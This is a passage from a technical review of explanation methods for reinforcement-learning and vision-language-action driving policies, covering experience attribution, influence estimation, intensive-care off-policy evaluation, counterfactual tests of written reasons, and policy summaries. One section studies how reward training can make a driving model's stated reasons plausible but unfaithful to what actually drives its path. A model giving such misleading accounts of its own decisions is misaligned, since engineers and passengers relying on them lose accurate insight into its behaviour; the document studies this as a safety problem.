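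Retraining soon becomes impractical. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated that retraining a simulated humanoid robot after each removal would take about 462 days in total, even if they removed experiences in groups of 5,000.

### A driver that learns from a table

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) uses a driver simple enough for an exact replay. Its policy is a table with one value, Q(s,a), for each combination of situation and action, and the car takes the action with the highest value. Every 0.2 seconds, the car steers left, straight or right and accelerates, coasts or brakes, which gives nine possible actions. Seven coarse features describe the situation, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to an object.

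After each action, the program updates one entry in the table:

new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s,a)]

The step size α is 1/n^0.6 at an entry's nth update, so later experiences change the entry less. If the action ends the episode, the update omits the term for the next state. The car earns reward for each metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal. It loses 100 for leaving the road and 1 for a minor hazard, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

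The car trained in CARLA in six stages, transferring knowledge from one to the next by starting each new stage with the previous stage's table. The last stage was the full task, a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. A rule-based teacher demonstrated some of the driving and could intervene in the last two stages.

Irfan and colleagues logged every update and marked those that involved a safety or task event as bad experiences. For each stage, they then replayed the log three ways: in full, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties. In the third version, leaving the road still ends the episode, so the car loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. The table shows the number of new starting positions, out of 40, from which the car reached the goal.

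| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | Complete | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences entirely. When only the penalty is removed, the car still receives reward for the metres it covered while leaving the road, whereas removing the whole experience lets the action keep more of its earlier value.

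The fall from 33 to 0 on the full task shows that the car's driving depended on something in those updates. It doesn't show that bad experiences matter more than ordinary ones, because the researchers did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. Many choices in the full task were also near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so even a small disturbance could change them. The researchers trained each stage only once.

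### The road departure in episode 435

To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at starts from which the version trained on the complete log reached the goal and a version trained on an edited log failed. Among the failing car's last ten decisions, they chose the latest one where the complete version would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference. They removed the group from the complete log if the failing version had been trained without bad experiences, and removed only the group's penalties if it had been trained without penalties.

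In the main example, the complete version steered left and braked, while the version without bad experiences went straight, accelerated and left the road. The search found a single update that explained the choice. In training episode 435, the car had gone straight and accelerated in the same coded situation and left the road. This lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53.

The update rule reproduces this fall. Because the episode ended there, the target was roughly the penalty alone, −100, and a step size of 0.064 gives:

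41.65 + 0.064 × (−100 − 41.65) ≈ 32.6

An entry reaches that step size at about its hundredth update, so the action seems to have been updated nearly a hundred times before in this situation. One more update was enough to change the decision. The table shows the margin in favour of braking left (its value minus that of accelerating straight ahead).

| Road departure in episode 435 | Margin | Action chosen |
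|---|---|---|
| Left out | −1.49 | Straight, accelerate |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Left, brake |
| Kept in full | 6.14 | Left, brake |

The experience raised the margin by 7.63. The penalty contributed 5.66 of this, and the other 1.97 came from the ordinary reward and the end of the episode. Without the penalty, the car would still have chosen to brake left, but by a narrow margin. Reward decomposition could also show how much penalties contribute to a choice, but it would not identify the recorded event. Tracing the choice to episode 435 lets a developer look up that episode and check whether the car really left the road and whether the place resembles the one where it will drive next.

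The researchers explained 47 decisions in this way. In 46 of them, a small group of bad experiences accounted for the choice between the two actions, and the median group contained one experience. Most groups consisted of earlier attempts at the rejected action in the same situation, and others came from the situation that action led to.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision. This is a weak test when values are stored in a table, because an update in one situation seldom affects a distant one. Removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same situation is more informative. It changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences, so bad experiences were not always the only ones that mattered.

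The explained situations also come from the failing car's route. The complete version passed through the same situation in only 38 of 140 cases, counted before the researchers merged duplicates. The explanations therefore often concern choices that the complete version would rarely have to make.

### Handing over the controls

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether the explained decisions affected the drive. They let a failing version drive up to the explained decision and then gave control to the complete version. In a second run, they gave control to the same version without the explaining experiences. They tried ten cases but excluded one because the car had deviated from its earlier route before the handover.

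The complete version reached the goal in three of the nine remaining cases. Without the explaining experiences, all nine ended in failure, with the same event and after the same number of steps as the original failure. This is good evidence that, in the three successful cases, a few past experiences kept the vehicle on the road.

In the other six, the handover came only one to four steps (at most 0.8 seconds) before the car left the road, which was too late to recover. To prevent such failures, a developer would have to explain an earlier decision. Nine cases are also too few to estimate how often the explained decision matters, since three successes in nine are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 70%. The nine came from starts the researchers had already used to decide whether the car could finish the stage.

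### What the starting table leaves unexplained

Each replay starts with the table that the stage inherited, and Irfan and colleagues edited only the current stage's updates, so all three versions kept whatever the car had learned earlier. For the full task, the starting table also includes what the car learned from earlier episodes of that task, because the log covers only the last 1,200 episodes.

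The method explains only the part of a decision that the current training stage added, not the part inherited from earlier stages. In an example with invented numbers, a car learns in one town to brake for pedestrians and is then retrained in another. When it arrives in the second town, braking is worth 6 more than continuing, and retraining raises this margin to 7. Removing every bad experience from the second town would leave a margin of about 6, so the car would still brake. The search would therefore find no group of experiences that explains the decision, even if the car had learned to brake entirely from collisions in the first town.

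This seems to have affected some of the 47 decisions. In five of them, the complete version chose an action whose value had never been updated. That value was still the one in the starting table, so no logged experience of the action could explain it.

Replaying all the stages would close part of this gap. The six logs contain about 627,000 updates, which is little work for a computer. With the missing episodes of the full task added, a program could start from the very first table, remove a collision from the pedestrian stage and show how the margin changes in the full task. For the two towns, an engineer would need four replays, which might give these invented results:

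| Collisions removed | Margin for braking | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Yes |
| Second town only | 6 | Yes |
| First town only | 4 | Yes |
| Both towns | −2 | No |

As with the policy that braked for either stripes or a pedestrian, removing one town at a time would make both seem unimportant. Testing every combination of even six training stages would take 64 replays.

A full replay would still keep the later experiences fixed, even though the earlier ones helped produce them. Without the collisions in the first town, the car would have driven differently in the second. It might have hit more pedestrians there and learned to brake from that. It might also have failed the test between stages, which required it to reach the goal from at least 16 of 20 starts. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that replay does not show what retraining would do. The difference between the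 two probably grows with each stage. To find out whether the car would have learned to brake in the second town anyway, an engineer would again need policies trained only there. Because exploration is partly random, one such policy would not be enough.

### Retraining a network without some of its data

A neural network uses the same weights for many situations instead of keeping a separate entry for each, so an update after a crash at a roundabout can affect a decision at a crossing. An engineer could still check for such an effect by retraining the network on an edited log, but each check would take a full training run.

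Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, reduced the number of runs by removing groups of similar recordings. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from fixed recordings and does not collect new ones. Removing a recording therefore cannot change which experiences come later. Their method, trajectory attribution, works as follows:

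1. A sequence model turns each trajectory, a recorded series of states, actions and rewards, into a list of numbers. A second program groups similar trajectories into clusters.
2. The researchers train one policy on all the data, and then one more for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
3. In the situation they want to explain, they compare the actions of all these policies. They attribute the decision to the cluster whose removal changes the action most. If several clusters tie, they choose the one whose removal changes the dataset least.

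*TREX* (2026) justifies working with trajectories on the grounds that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences. But a long trajectory can mix several behaviours, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides it into shorter segments, each with one behaviour.

In a small grid world, Deshmukh and colleagues attributed an agent's move to the right partly to training trajectories that had never passed through the square it was in. A search limited to similar situations would have missed those trajectories.

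The results for Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight clusters produced a policy that disagreed with the original in 90% to 94% of situations. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two policies that chose at random would disagree about 94% of the time. The retraining seems to have changed almost every decision, so it is hard to attribute any particular change to one cluster. Retraining on the complete data with a different random seed would have shown how much two policies differ even when no cluster is removed.

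Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people which trajectory best explained the agent's move in the grid world. The participants chose the method's answer 70% of the time. The researchers interpret the other 30% as cases where people failed to identify what influenced the agent, but the method could have been wrong in those cases. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. They found partial support for its other main claims, including the influence of distant trajectories, but could not support the claim about people because the original study was so limited.

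Deshmukh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their numerical summaries of datasets could help study transfer by comparing source and target data. A team that kept the recordings from both towns could also leave out one town's clusters at a time and see which removals stop the car from braking.

### Estimating influence without retraining

During training, Hiraoka and colleagues assign each group of experiences a random half of the network's parameters, and only that half learns from the group. To estimate the group's influence, they switch that half off and test the other half. For the humanoid robot, this took about a day and a half instead of 462 days.

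In a simulated hopping robot, the researchers used this method to delete the most harmful group from the worst training runs, which raised the average return from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. This is useful for repairing an agent, but the check on the estimates was weak. The researchers tested whether an experience improved the network's performance on that same experience, and the estimate had the expected sign in more than 70% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the task and the part of the network. They did not compare the estimates with actual retraining. The half that did not learn from a crash may also have learned from later drives that went differently because of the crash.

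Hiraoka and colleagues found that, as training continued, the oldest experiences had the most influence on the network's predictions of those experiences' value. In a transferred policy, the oldest experiences come from the source, so this pattern is a reason to look for lasting source knowledge. However, they found the pattern within single tasks. Their method also has to be in place from the start of training, so a team that inherits an ordinary network cannot use it to examine the earlier training.

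Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, work with PPO, a common algorithm that collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and then collects a new batch. They score each record in a batch by comparing two gradients:

influence score = (gradient of log π(a|s)) · (gradient of the training objective for the record)

The first gradient gives the change in the weights that would raise the probability of action a in situation s. The second gives the change that training on the record produces. If the two changes point in similar directions, the score is positive, and training on the record made the action more likely.

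Hu and colleagues followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone better than expected, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with the car close behind another. Once the car had learned the behaviour, most influence scores were near zero and mainly noise.

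That last phase would be a problem after transfer. If a car already slows down reliably when it reaches the second town, the records from that town may all score near zero. The engineer could conclude that the car had not learned the behaviour there, but she could not use the scores to find the records it had learned from. Hu and colleagues limit their method to one batch because earlier experience also affects what the agent collects later. They acknowledge that the scores cannot be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record.

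*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimate over several batches. It accounts for how removing a record would change each later update, and how the changed policy would then collect different data. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful in the short term were beneficial in the long term. An explanation based on one batch could therefore wrongly identify a helpful experience as harmful.

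They also compared their estimates with real retraining over two batches. The rank correlation was 0.19 for a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 for the half-cheetah. For TracIn, on which Hu and colleagues based their scores, it was 0.06 and 0.14. A correlation of 0.22 means that the estimates account for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of real effects. Including the change in later data hardly altered the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that this change usually has a small effect, but that the effect may not be small everywhere. It could be larger for a car, since one crash can teach the car to avoid a road, and it would then collect no more experience there.

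Weak estimates can still improve training. When Liu and colleagues removed the records with the worst scores, their agents needed on average 42.8% less new experience to reach the same performance. A filter helps if it is right somewhat more often than wrong over thousands of records, but an investigator needs a much more reliable estimate to determine whether one recorded near miss caused one fatal decision.

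### Suspicious records in intensive care

Hospitals face a similar problem when they want to judge a treatment policy before using it on patients. They can estimate its return from records of what doctors did in the past, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, looked for individual records that had a large effect on this estimate:

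influence = |estimate without the record − estimate with it| / |estimate with it|

They explain an estimate of the policy's quality rather than one of its decisions, but a hospital might rely on that estimate when deciding whether to use the policy.

One study used intensive-care data on patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the treatment that doctors had most often given in the 50 most similar cases. The evaluation used 6,863 *transitions*, each recording a patient's condition, the treatment and the condition at the next time step. Six of these transitions each changed the estimate of the policy's performance by more than 5%.

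An intensive-care doctor working with the team reviewed these cases. The charts showed the treatments, blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness, including the periods just before and after the flagged transition. Gottesman and colleagues describe two cases in detail:

- In one, a patient's blood pressure appeared to fall sharply, but nobody gave any treatment. This transition alone had an influence of 29%. The patient was alert and the other signs were normal, so the doctor judged that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless drop. The researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading.
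- In the other, a patient deteriorated suddenly, but the records showed treatment only at the next time step. The doctor attributed this to an error in the recorded time, and the researchers moved the treatment one step earlier.

After each correction, the transition's influence was too low for the program to flag it. The doctor could find these errors by checking six cases instead of thousands, and needed medical knowledge but didn't have to understand the algorithm. This is stronger evidence of practical use than most explanation methods have, although it comes from one doctor and past records. The study did not test whether the corrections led to better treatment, and the program would not flag an error that affects many records slightly.

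The list also depends on how the researchers calculate the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues applied three standard estimators to the same data from a cancer simulator and found that the five most influential patient histories were a different set for each. A team that changes its evaluation method therefore has to repeat the review.

The program can reject an evaluation without an expert when an influential record leads to a situation in which the policy would choose a treatment that nobody received in any similar case. In one such test in the cancer simulator, the estimate was wrong by 38%. The same problem could arise if a team evaluated a transferred driving policy on recordings of human drivers in the new town. If the policy would brake where no recorded driver did, the recordings could not show what happens after braking.

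## Written reasons from driving models built on language models

Tracing a decision to past experience requires a record of that experience, and hardly anyone has a usable one for *vision-language-action models*, a growing family of driving systems. Such a model starts as a network already trained on huge collections of text and images. A driving team then adapts it to output a path for the car and often trains it further with reinforcement learning. Many of these models also write a reason before each manoeuvre, such as "slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk". That reason helps a safety engineer only if the car slows down because of the pedestrian.

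### What pretraining passes on

The general-purpose network is the source and driving is the target, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Developers hope to transfer knowledge that driving recordings seldom contain, such as the fact that a child may follow a ball into the road.

NVIDIA describes one such system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The system starts from Cosmos-Reason, a network trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to acquire "physical common sense". NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples, along with material from fields such as robotics, health care and logistics. Some of the knowledge also came from other language models, each with its own training history. DeepSeek-R1 produced some of the reasoning examples, and models such as Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 labelled driving recordings.

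Nobody can list everything the driving model learned from the earlier models and their training data. The knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and no one can afford to retrain the whole chain of models without, say, every text about cyclists to see what those texts contributed. Engineers can only sample the knowledge by asking the model questions.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models with general models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in street scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Cosmos-Reason 2 answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model matched with it, answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. Two other driving models scored 2 and 11 percentage points below the general model they shared.

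Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference between those two models to the rewards in their reinforcement learning, but the models differ in other ways too. The scoring also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a model that kept its knowledge but stopped answering "yes" or "no" would seem to have lost that knowledge. Even so, a team can't assume that a driving model has kept the original network's knowledge.

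### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons

NVIDIA trains the driving model in three stages:

1. The network learns to output acceleration and steering from recorded human driving. A second, smaller network learns to turn its internal state into a smooth path covering about six seconds.
2. The model learns to write reasons from 700,000 video segments, each with a recorded path and a short explanation of the driver's decision.
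3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several pairs of reason and path for the same scene. Training makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely.

Observers, mostly language models, write the explanations in stage 2. They use the six seconds of video after the decision to see what the driver did, but they may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before it, so they can't cite something that hadn't happened yet. The drivers never gave their own reasons, so if one slowed for a pothole while a pedestrian stood nearby, an observer could wrongly cite the pedestrian as the cause.

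The reward in stage 3 has three parts:

- For reasoning quality, a large language model compares the written reason with the reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 5.
- For agreement, a program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
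- For path quality, the model loses reward for departing from the human driver's path, for colliding with other road users and for jerky movement.

The table shows the effect of adding these rewards one at a time. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
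| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasoning, its written explanations improved but matched its driving less often. Someone who judged the model by these explanations would have trusted it more, even though they had become a less reliable guide to its driving. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving reversed this decline. However, the agreement score appears to use the same rule as the reward, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that rule. These results also come from a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

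### The developers' case

*Alpamayo-R1* gives three arguments for written reasons. First, the reasons let a model consider alternatives before acting and let another program check its decisions. Second, people can read them. Third, they can be rewarded in training. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) likewise argues that explanations can support safety analysis as well as public trust.

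Some evidence suggests that learning to give reasons improves driving. NVIDIA compared its model with one trained on the same recordings without reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model trained with reasons left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the other model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were 2 to 3 percentage points, so this difference could be due to chance.

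In a separate test on difficult recordings, NVIDIA measured how far the best of six predicted paths was from the human driver's. The error was 0.994 metres without reasons and 0.868 metres with them. A third version, which named its manoeuvres but gave no reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres. About half of the improvement therefore came from naming the manoeuvres alone.

These comparisons do not show whether writing the text helps while the car is driving or whether learning to write it improved the network during training. One result from robots that handle objects suggests the latter. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a robot model succeeded in 93.0% of trials with its written reasoning and in 92.7% when the researchers left the reasoning empty. If driving models behave similarly, developers could save time by having them skip the text while driving. Alpamayo-R1 spends 70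 of the 99 milliseconds it needs for each decision writing this text.

### Explanations from a model that does not drive

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) keeps driving and explaining separate. A conventional reinforcement-learning network drives a car in the SUMO traffic simulator. The network receives eight numbers, including the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light, and chooses one of seven changes in speed. A passenger can ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop.

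A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interprets the passenger's request and decides whether the car's action conflicts with it. If so, it writes the passenger a sentence or two of explanation. It receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, but nothing from inside the driving network. It is instructed to give the most safety-relevant nearby reason in a friendly and reassuring tone. The explanation is therefore plausible, but may not match why the driving network chose the action.

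In one example, a passenger has asked for a fast ride and the car slows down. The written explanation is that a traffic light is just ahead. To teach the network to stop, Braoui and colleagues placed an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, so the network may have learned to brake based on the distance to that vehicle and ignore the light's colour. This doesn't matter to the passenger, because the light caused the invisible vehicle to appear. It would matter to an engineer who moved the network to a car without invisible vehicles, because that car might drive through red lights.

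Because of this separation, a wrong explanation cannot make the car drive badly, and an engineer can easily check an explanation by changing the light's colour, one of the eight inputs, and seeing whether the car still brakes. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations by reading examples and did not run this check. In their test of passenger requests, the language model interpreted 32 of 33 correctly. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort, although the system asks passengers to confirm before it acts.

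### Changing the reason

A model that writes its reason before it plans a path may be more trustworthy if the text influences the plan. Atakishiyev and colleagues class natural-language explanations as intrinsic, meaning built into the model. But Alpamayo-R1 could plan a path without using its written reason, because its path network can also draw on the camera images directly.

An engineer can test whether a model's written reason affects its driving by changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", keeping the images the same, and checking whether the planned path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four driving models with two sets of recordings, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV. They measured the average distance between the original and new paths,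 then subtracted the change caused by rewording alone. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

The last column of the table is from a separate test without edits. It shows how often the path ended on the side (left or right) given in the model's own text.

| Model and recordings | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked | Stated side matched |
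|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 2.37 m | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m | 89% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m | 46% |

In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the written reason affected the path more than changing its meaning did. When researchers changed ORION's written decision to a different manoeuvre, the path moved no more than when they only reworded it. Engineers should not treat such text as the cause of the driving.

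Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently. Deleting its reason changed the path barely more than rewording it did, but a false reason moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.09 metres at the end. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reason and path weak because 0.64 metres is only 19% of the change from blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and 2 metres is more than half the width of a typical lane. Distance alone also doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction implied by the false reason.

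Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they tested only one scene. Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded events, so their average is the better guide.

Reinforcement learning may have made the path depend more on the text, as NVIDIA intended, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5.

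It isn't obvious that a car should follow its text, however. If a pedestrian is in the road and the text wrongly describes the road as clear, a safe car brakes anyway. But text that the car doesn't have to follow is a poor explanation of what the car does. Developers who make the planned path depend more strongly on the text also make it easier for false text to cause a crash.

### Changing the scene

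Editing the scene avoids this problem, because the model writes a new reason and plans a new path from the edited scene. If the car was braking for the pedestrian, removing her should change both the written reason and the path. If only the written reason changes, the car was probably braking for something else, or had a second reason to brake, such as a red light.

Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing program to remove objects named in the models' reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They did this for 425 combinations of a model and an object. None of the reasons given for the edited images described the removed object as still present. This is encouraging, but a program that only captioned the image would pass the same test.

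The path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's written reason was to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the reason changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers found such cases by inspection and do not report how common they are.

They also removed only objects that the text mentioned. Suppose a car brakes because of painted stripes, but its written reason is "braking for the pedestrian". Removing the pedestrian might reveal the mistake, but only removing the unmentioned stripes would identify the real cause.

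Chembu and colleagues changed the scene in words instead. They asked models to plan a path as if, for example, the light were red, and compared the result with a reference path. Some models hardly changed their plans and others overreacted. These results are harder to interpret than results from edited images, because the camera images still showed the original scene and a model might reasonably rely on them over the prompt.

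They also found almost no correlation between how well the 13 models answered questions about causes and how accurately they predicted paths (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Still, a model that does well on one task may not do well on the other. UniDrive-VLA, for example, predicted paths most accurately but came seventh on the questions.

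### Removing the image

If a model gives plausible answers even without an image, their plausibility is not evidence that it used the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) included text-only questions in a benchmark of 20,498 driving questions and answers. According to a summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), models often gave plausible answers without properly using the image. In one set of questions about the car's behaviour, about 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight", so a model could score well without the image.

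That benchmark tests models' answers to questions, not the reasons a model writes before driving. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, came closer to testing those reasons by training driving models with different information removed. One model wrote no reasons and received no images, only text giving the car's current state, past movement and navigation goal. Its planning scores still matched or exceeded those of a model that also received images and wrote reasons. This resembles the imitation policies that learned to extend the car's past path.

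In their other models, removing the reasons made little difference, while removing information about the car's motion and route caused large drops. Further reinforcement learning did not restore the link between reasons and plans. But Song and colleagues rewarded accurate positions and speeds and correctly formatted text, not agreement between the text and the plan, so their result doesn't rule out that NVIDIA's reward could help.

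The models that Manalu and colleagues tested did use their cameras, since blanking the cameras moved the path by 2.4 to 3.3 metres. The two findings are compatible because a model trained with images may come to depend on them, even if one trained without images can learn to manage. Manalu and colleagues did not report whether the written reasons remained plausible when the cameras were blanked.

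### Why rewarding agreement is not enough

In 93% of cases on DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its text, but rewriting the text had little effect on the path. Both the text and the path could depend on something else, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. If the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and turn left without using the text to plan the turn.

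An agreement reward cannot distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two models each brake in 40 scenes and write "braking for the pedestrian" every time. The first plans its path from the text and the second directly from the images, but both receive the full reward. If an engineer changes the text to "the road is clear", the first model no longer brakes and the second still does.

NVIDIA's check also compares only behaviour. The texts "braking for the pedestrian" and "braking for the stripes" receive the same agreement reward if the car brakes. The reasoning reward does depend on the stated cause, but it is based on a comparison with the reference explanation, not with what influenced the model. Where people cross only on stripes, a model that brakes for the stripes earns the highest score by writing "pedestrian". Training would then teach the model to cite the pedestrian while it still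 brakes for the stripes, and an engineer who read its explanations before sending it to the second town would expect it to brake for people anywhere.

Low agreement can also be misleading. The two Alpamayo models ended on the side given in their written reasons only about half the time, which looks no better than chance. However, NVIDIA's list of manoeuvres includes small nudges within a lane, after which the car returns to the centre. On a road that bends left, a car can also nudge right as stated and still end up further left. NVIDIA's check compares manoeuvres instead of end points, which may partly explain why its agreement was higher, at 0.83 to 0.85, though it used a smaller model and different recordings.

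A program that checks for disagreement between the text and the path while the car drives could still be useful. It could slow the car when the model writes that it should stop but plans a path that continues. But it would miss the braking habit above, because the text and the path would agree until the first pedestrian crossed away from the stripes. They might agree even then, if the model wrote "road clear" and drove on.

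A better reward would use edited scenes. The model would earn the reward for naming the pedestrian only if removing her changed the path, and would lose it if removing something it hadn't named, such as the stripes, changed the path more. Each training example would need several versions of the same scene, which would take a lot of work to make from real recordings but would be feasible in a simulator.

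## Whether explanations prevent bad deployments

Suppose an engineer correctly finds that a policy brakes for painted stripes instead of pedestrians. The finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. An explanation can prevent a crash only if it leads someone to the right conclusion in time and that person can change what the car does.

Most explanations shown while the car is moving come too late to act on. If a passenger needs two seconds to read a sentence, a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time, twice the distance it needs to stop on dry asphalt. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that handing control back to a human driver also usually takes a few seconds. Explanations are more useful to an engineer who decides whether to release a policy, or to an investigator who can stop the rest of a fleet after one incident. These readers have more time, but a policy that acts every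 0.2 seconds makes 18,000 decisions an hour, far too many for them to look at.

### Choosing which situations to show

A *policy summary* reduces those decisions to a few short clips. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It selects situations in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where continuing straight on would mean a long detour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of a state s:

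I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

This is the value of the best available action minus the value of the worst. The program works as follows:

1. The agent acts in simulation, and the program calculates I(s) at every step.
2. If the new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it takes that state's place.
3. The program also stores the states and actions just before and after it, so that a viewer sees a clip and not a single frame.

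For a policy that always takes the action it values most, importance equals the weight that VIPER gives a state when it extracts a decision tree. In the crossing example, a state with a person in front of the car has an importance of 93.5, and one with an empty road has an importance of 1. A five-state summary could therefore consist entirely of nearly identical pedestrian states. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, so a motorway exit with an importance of 3 can stay in the summary.

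However, the Q-values are the policy's own estimates. If the policy that brakes for stripes encounters a person crossing where there are no stripes, it may assign Q-values like those for an empty road, which gives the scene an importance of 1 instead of 93.5. HIGHLIGHTS would then leave out the clip that a reviewer most needs to see, and the other clips would show the car braking correctly at crossings. An engineer could reduce this risk by ranking scenes with a measure that doesn't come from the policy, such as the smallest distance between the car and a person.

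*I Don't Think So* also points out that two agents' summaries may look similar even if one agent is much more capable, because the agents may act alike in the states that matter most to them. The paper proposes showing people the situations where they disagree. To check a transferred policy, an engineer could compare it with one trained only in the target town. The pedestrian away from the stripes would then qualify for the summary, because one policy brakes and the other doesn't. This works only if the simulation includes such a pedestrian and the comparison policy hasn't learned the same habit.

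### What people conclude

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two early studies of summaries of agents' behavior. In one, people saw critical states, where the choice of action matters greatly, for two Pong policies, one of which had trained for much longer. In the other, people compared three Pacman agents with different amounts of training and judged their relative skill better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from other summaries.

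In the 2018 Pong study, Sandy Huang and colleagues concluded that critical states help people decide whether to deploy a policy and when to take control from it. They addressed the right question for safety, but their test was easier than a real deployment decision because the agents' training differed so much that a game score would also have separated them. A car that brakes for stripes may have an excellent score in its first town, so its reviewers need to notice a fault that the score does not reflect.

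People seem to be much worse at that. In the strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, most people who saw the agent's reward bars missed the error the bars revealed. A newer study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), asked people what an agent was trying to achieve. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost 0.5 points for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

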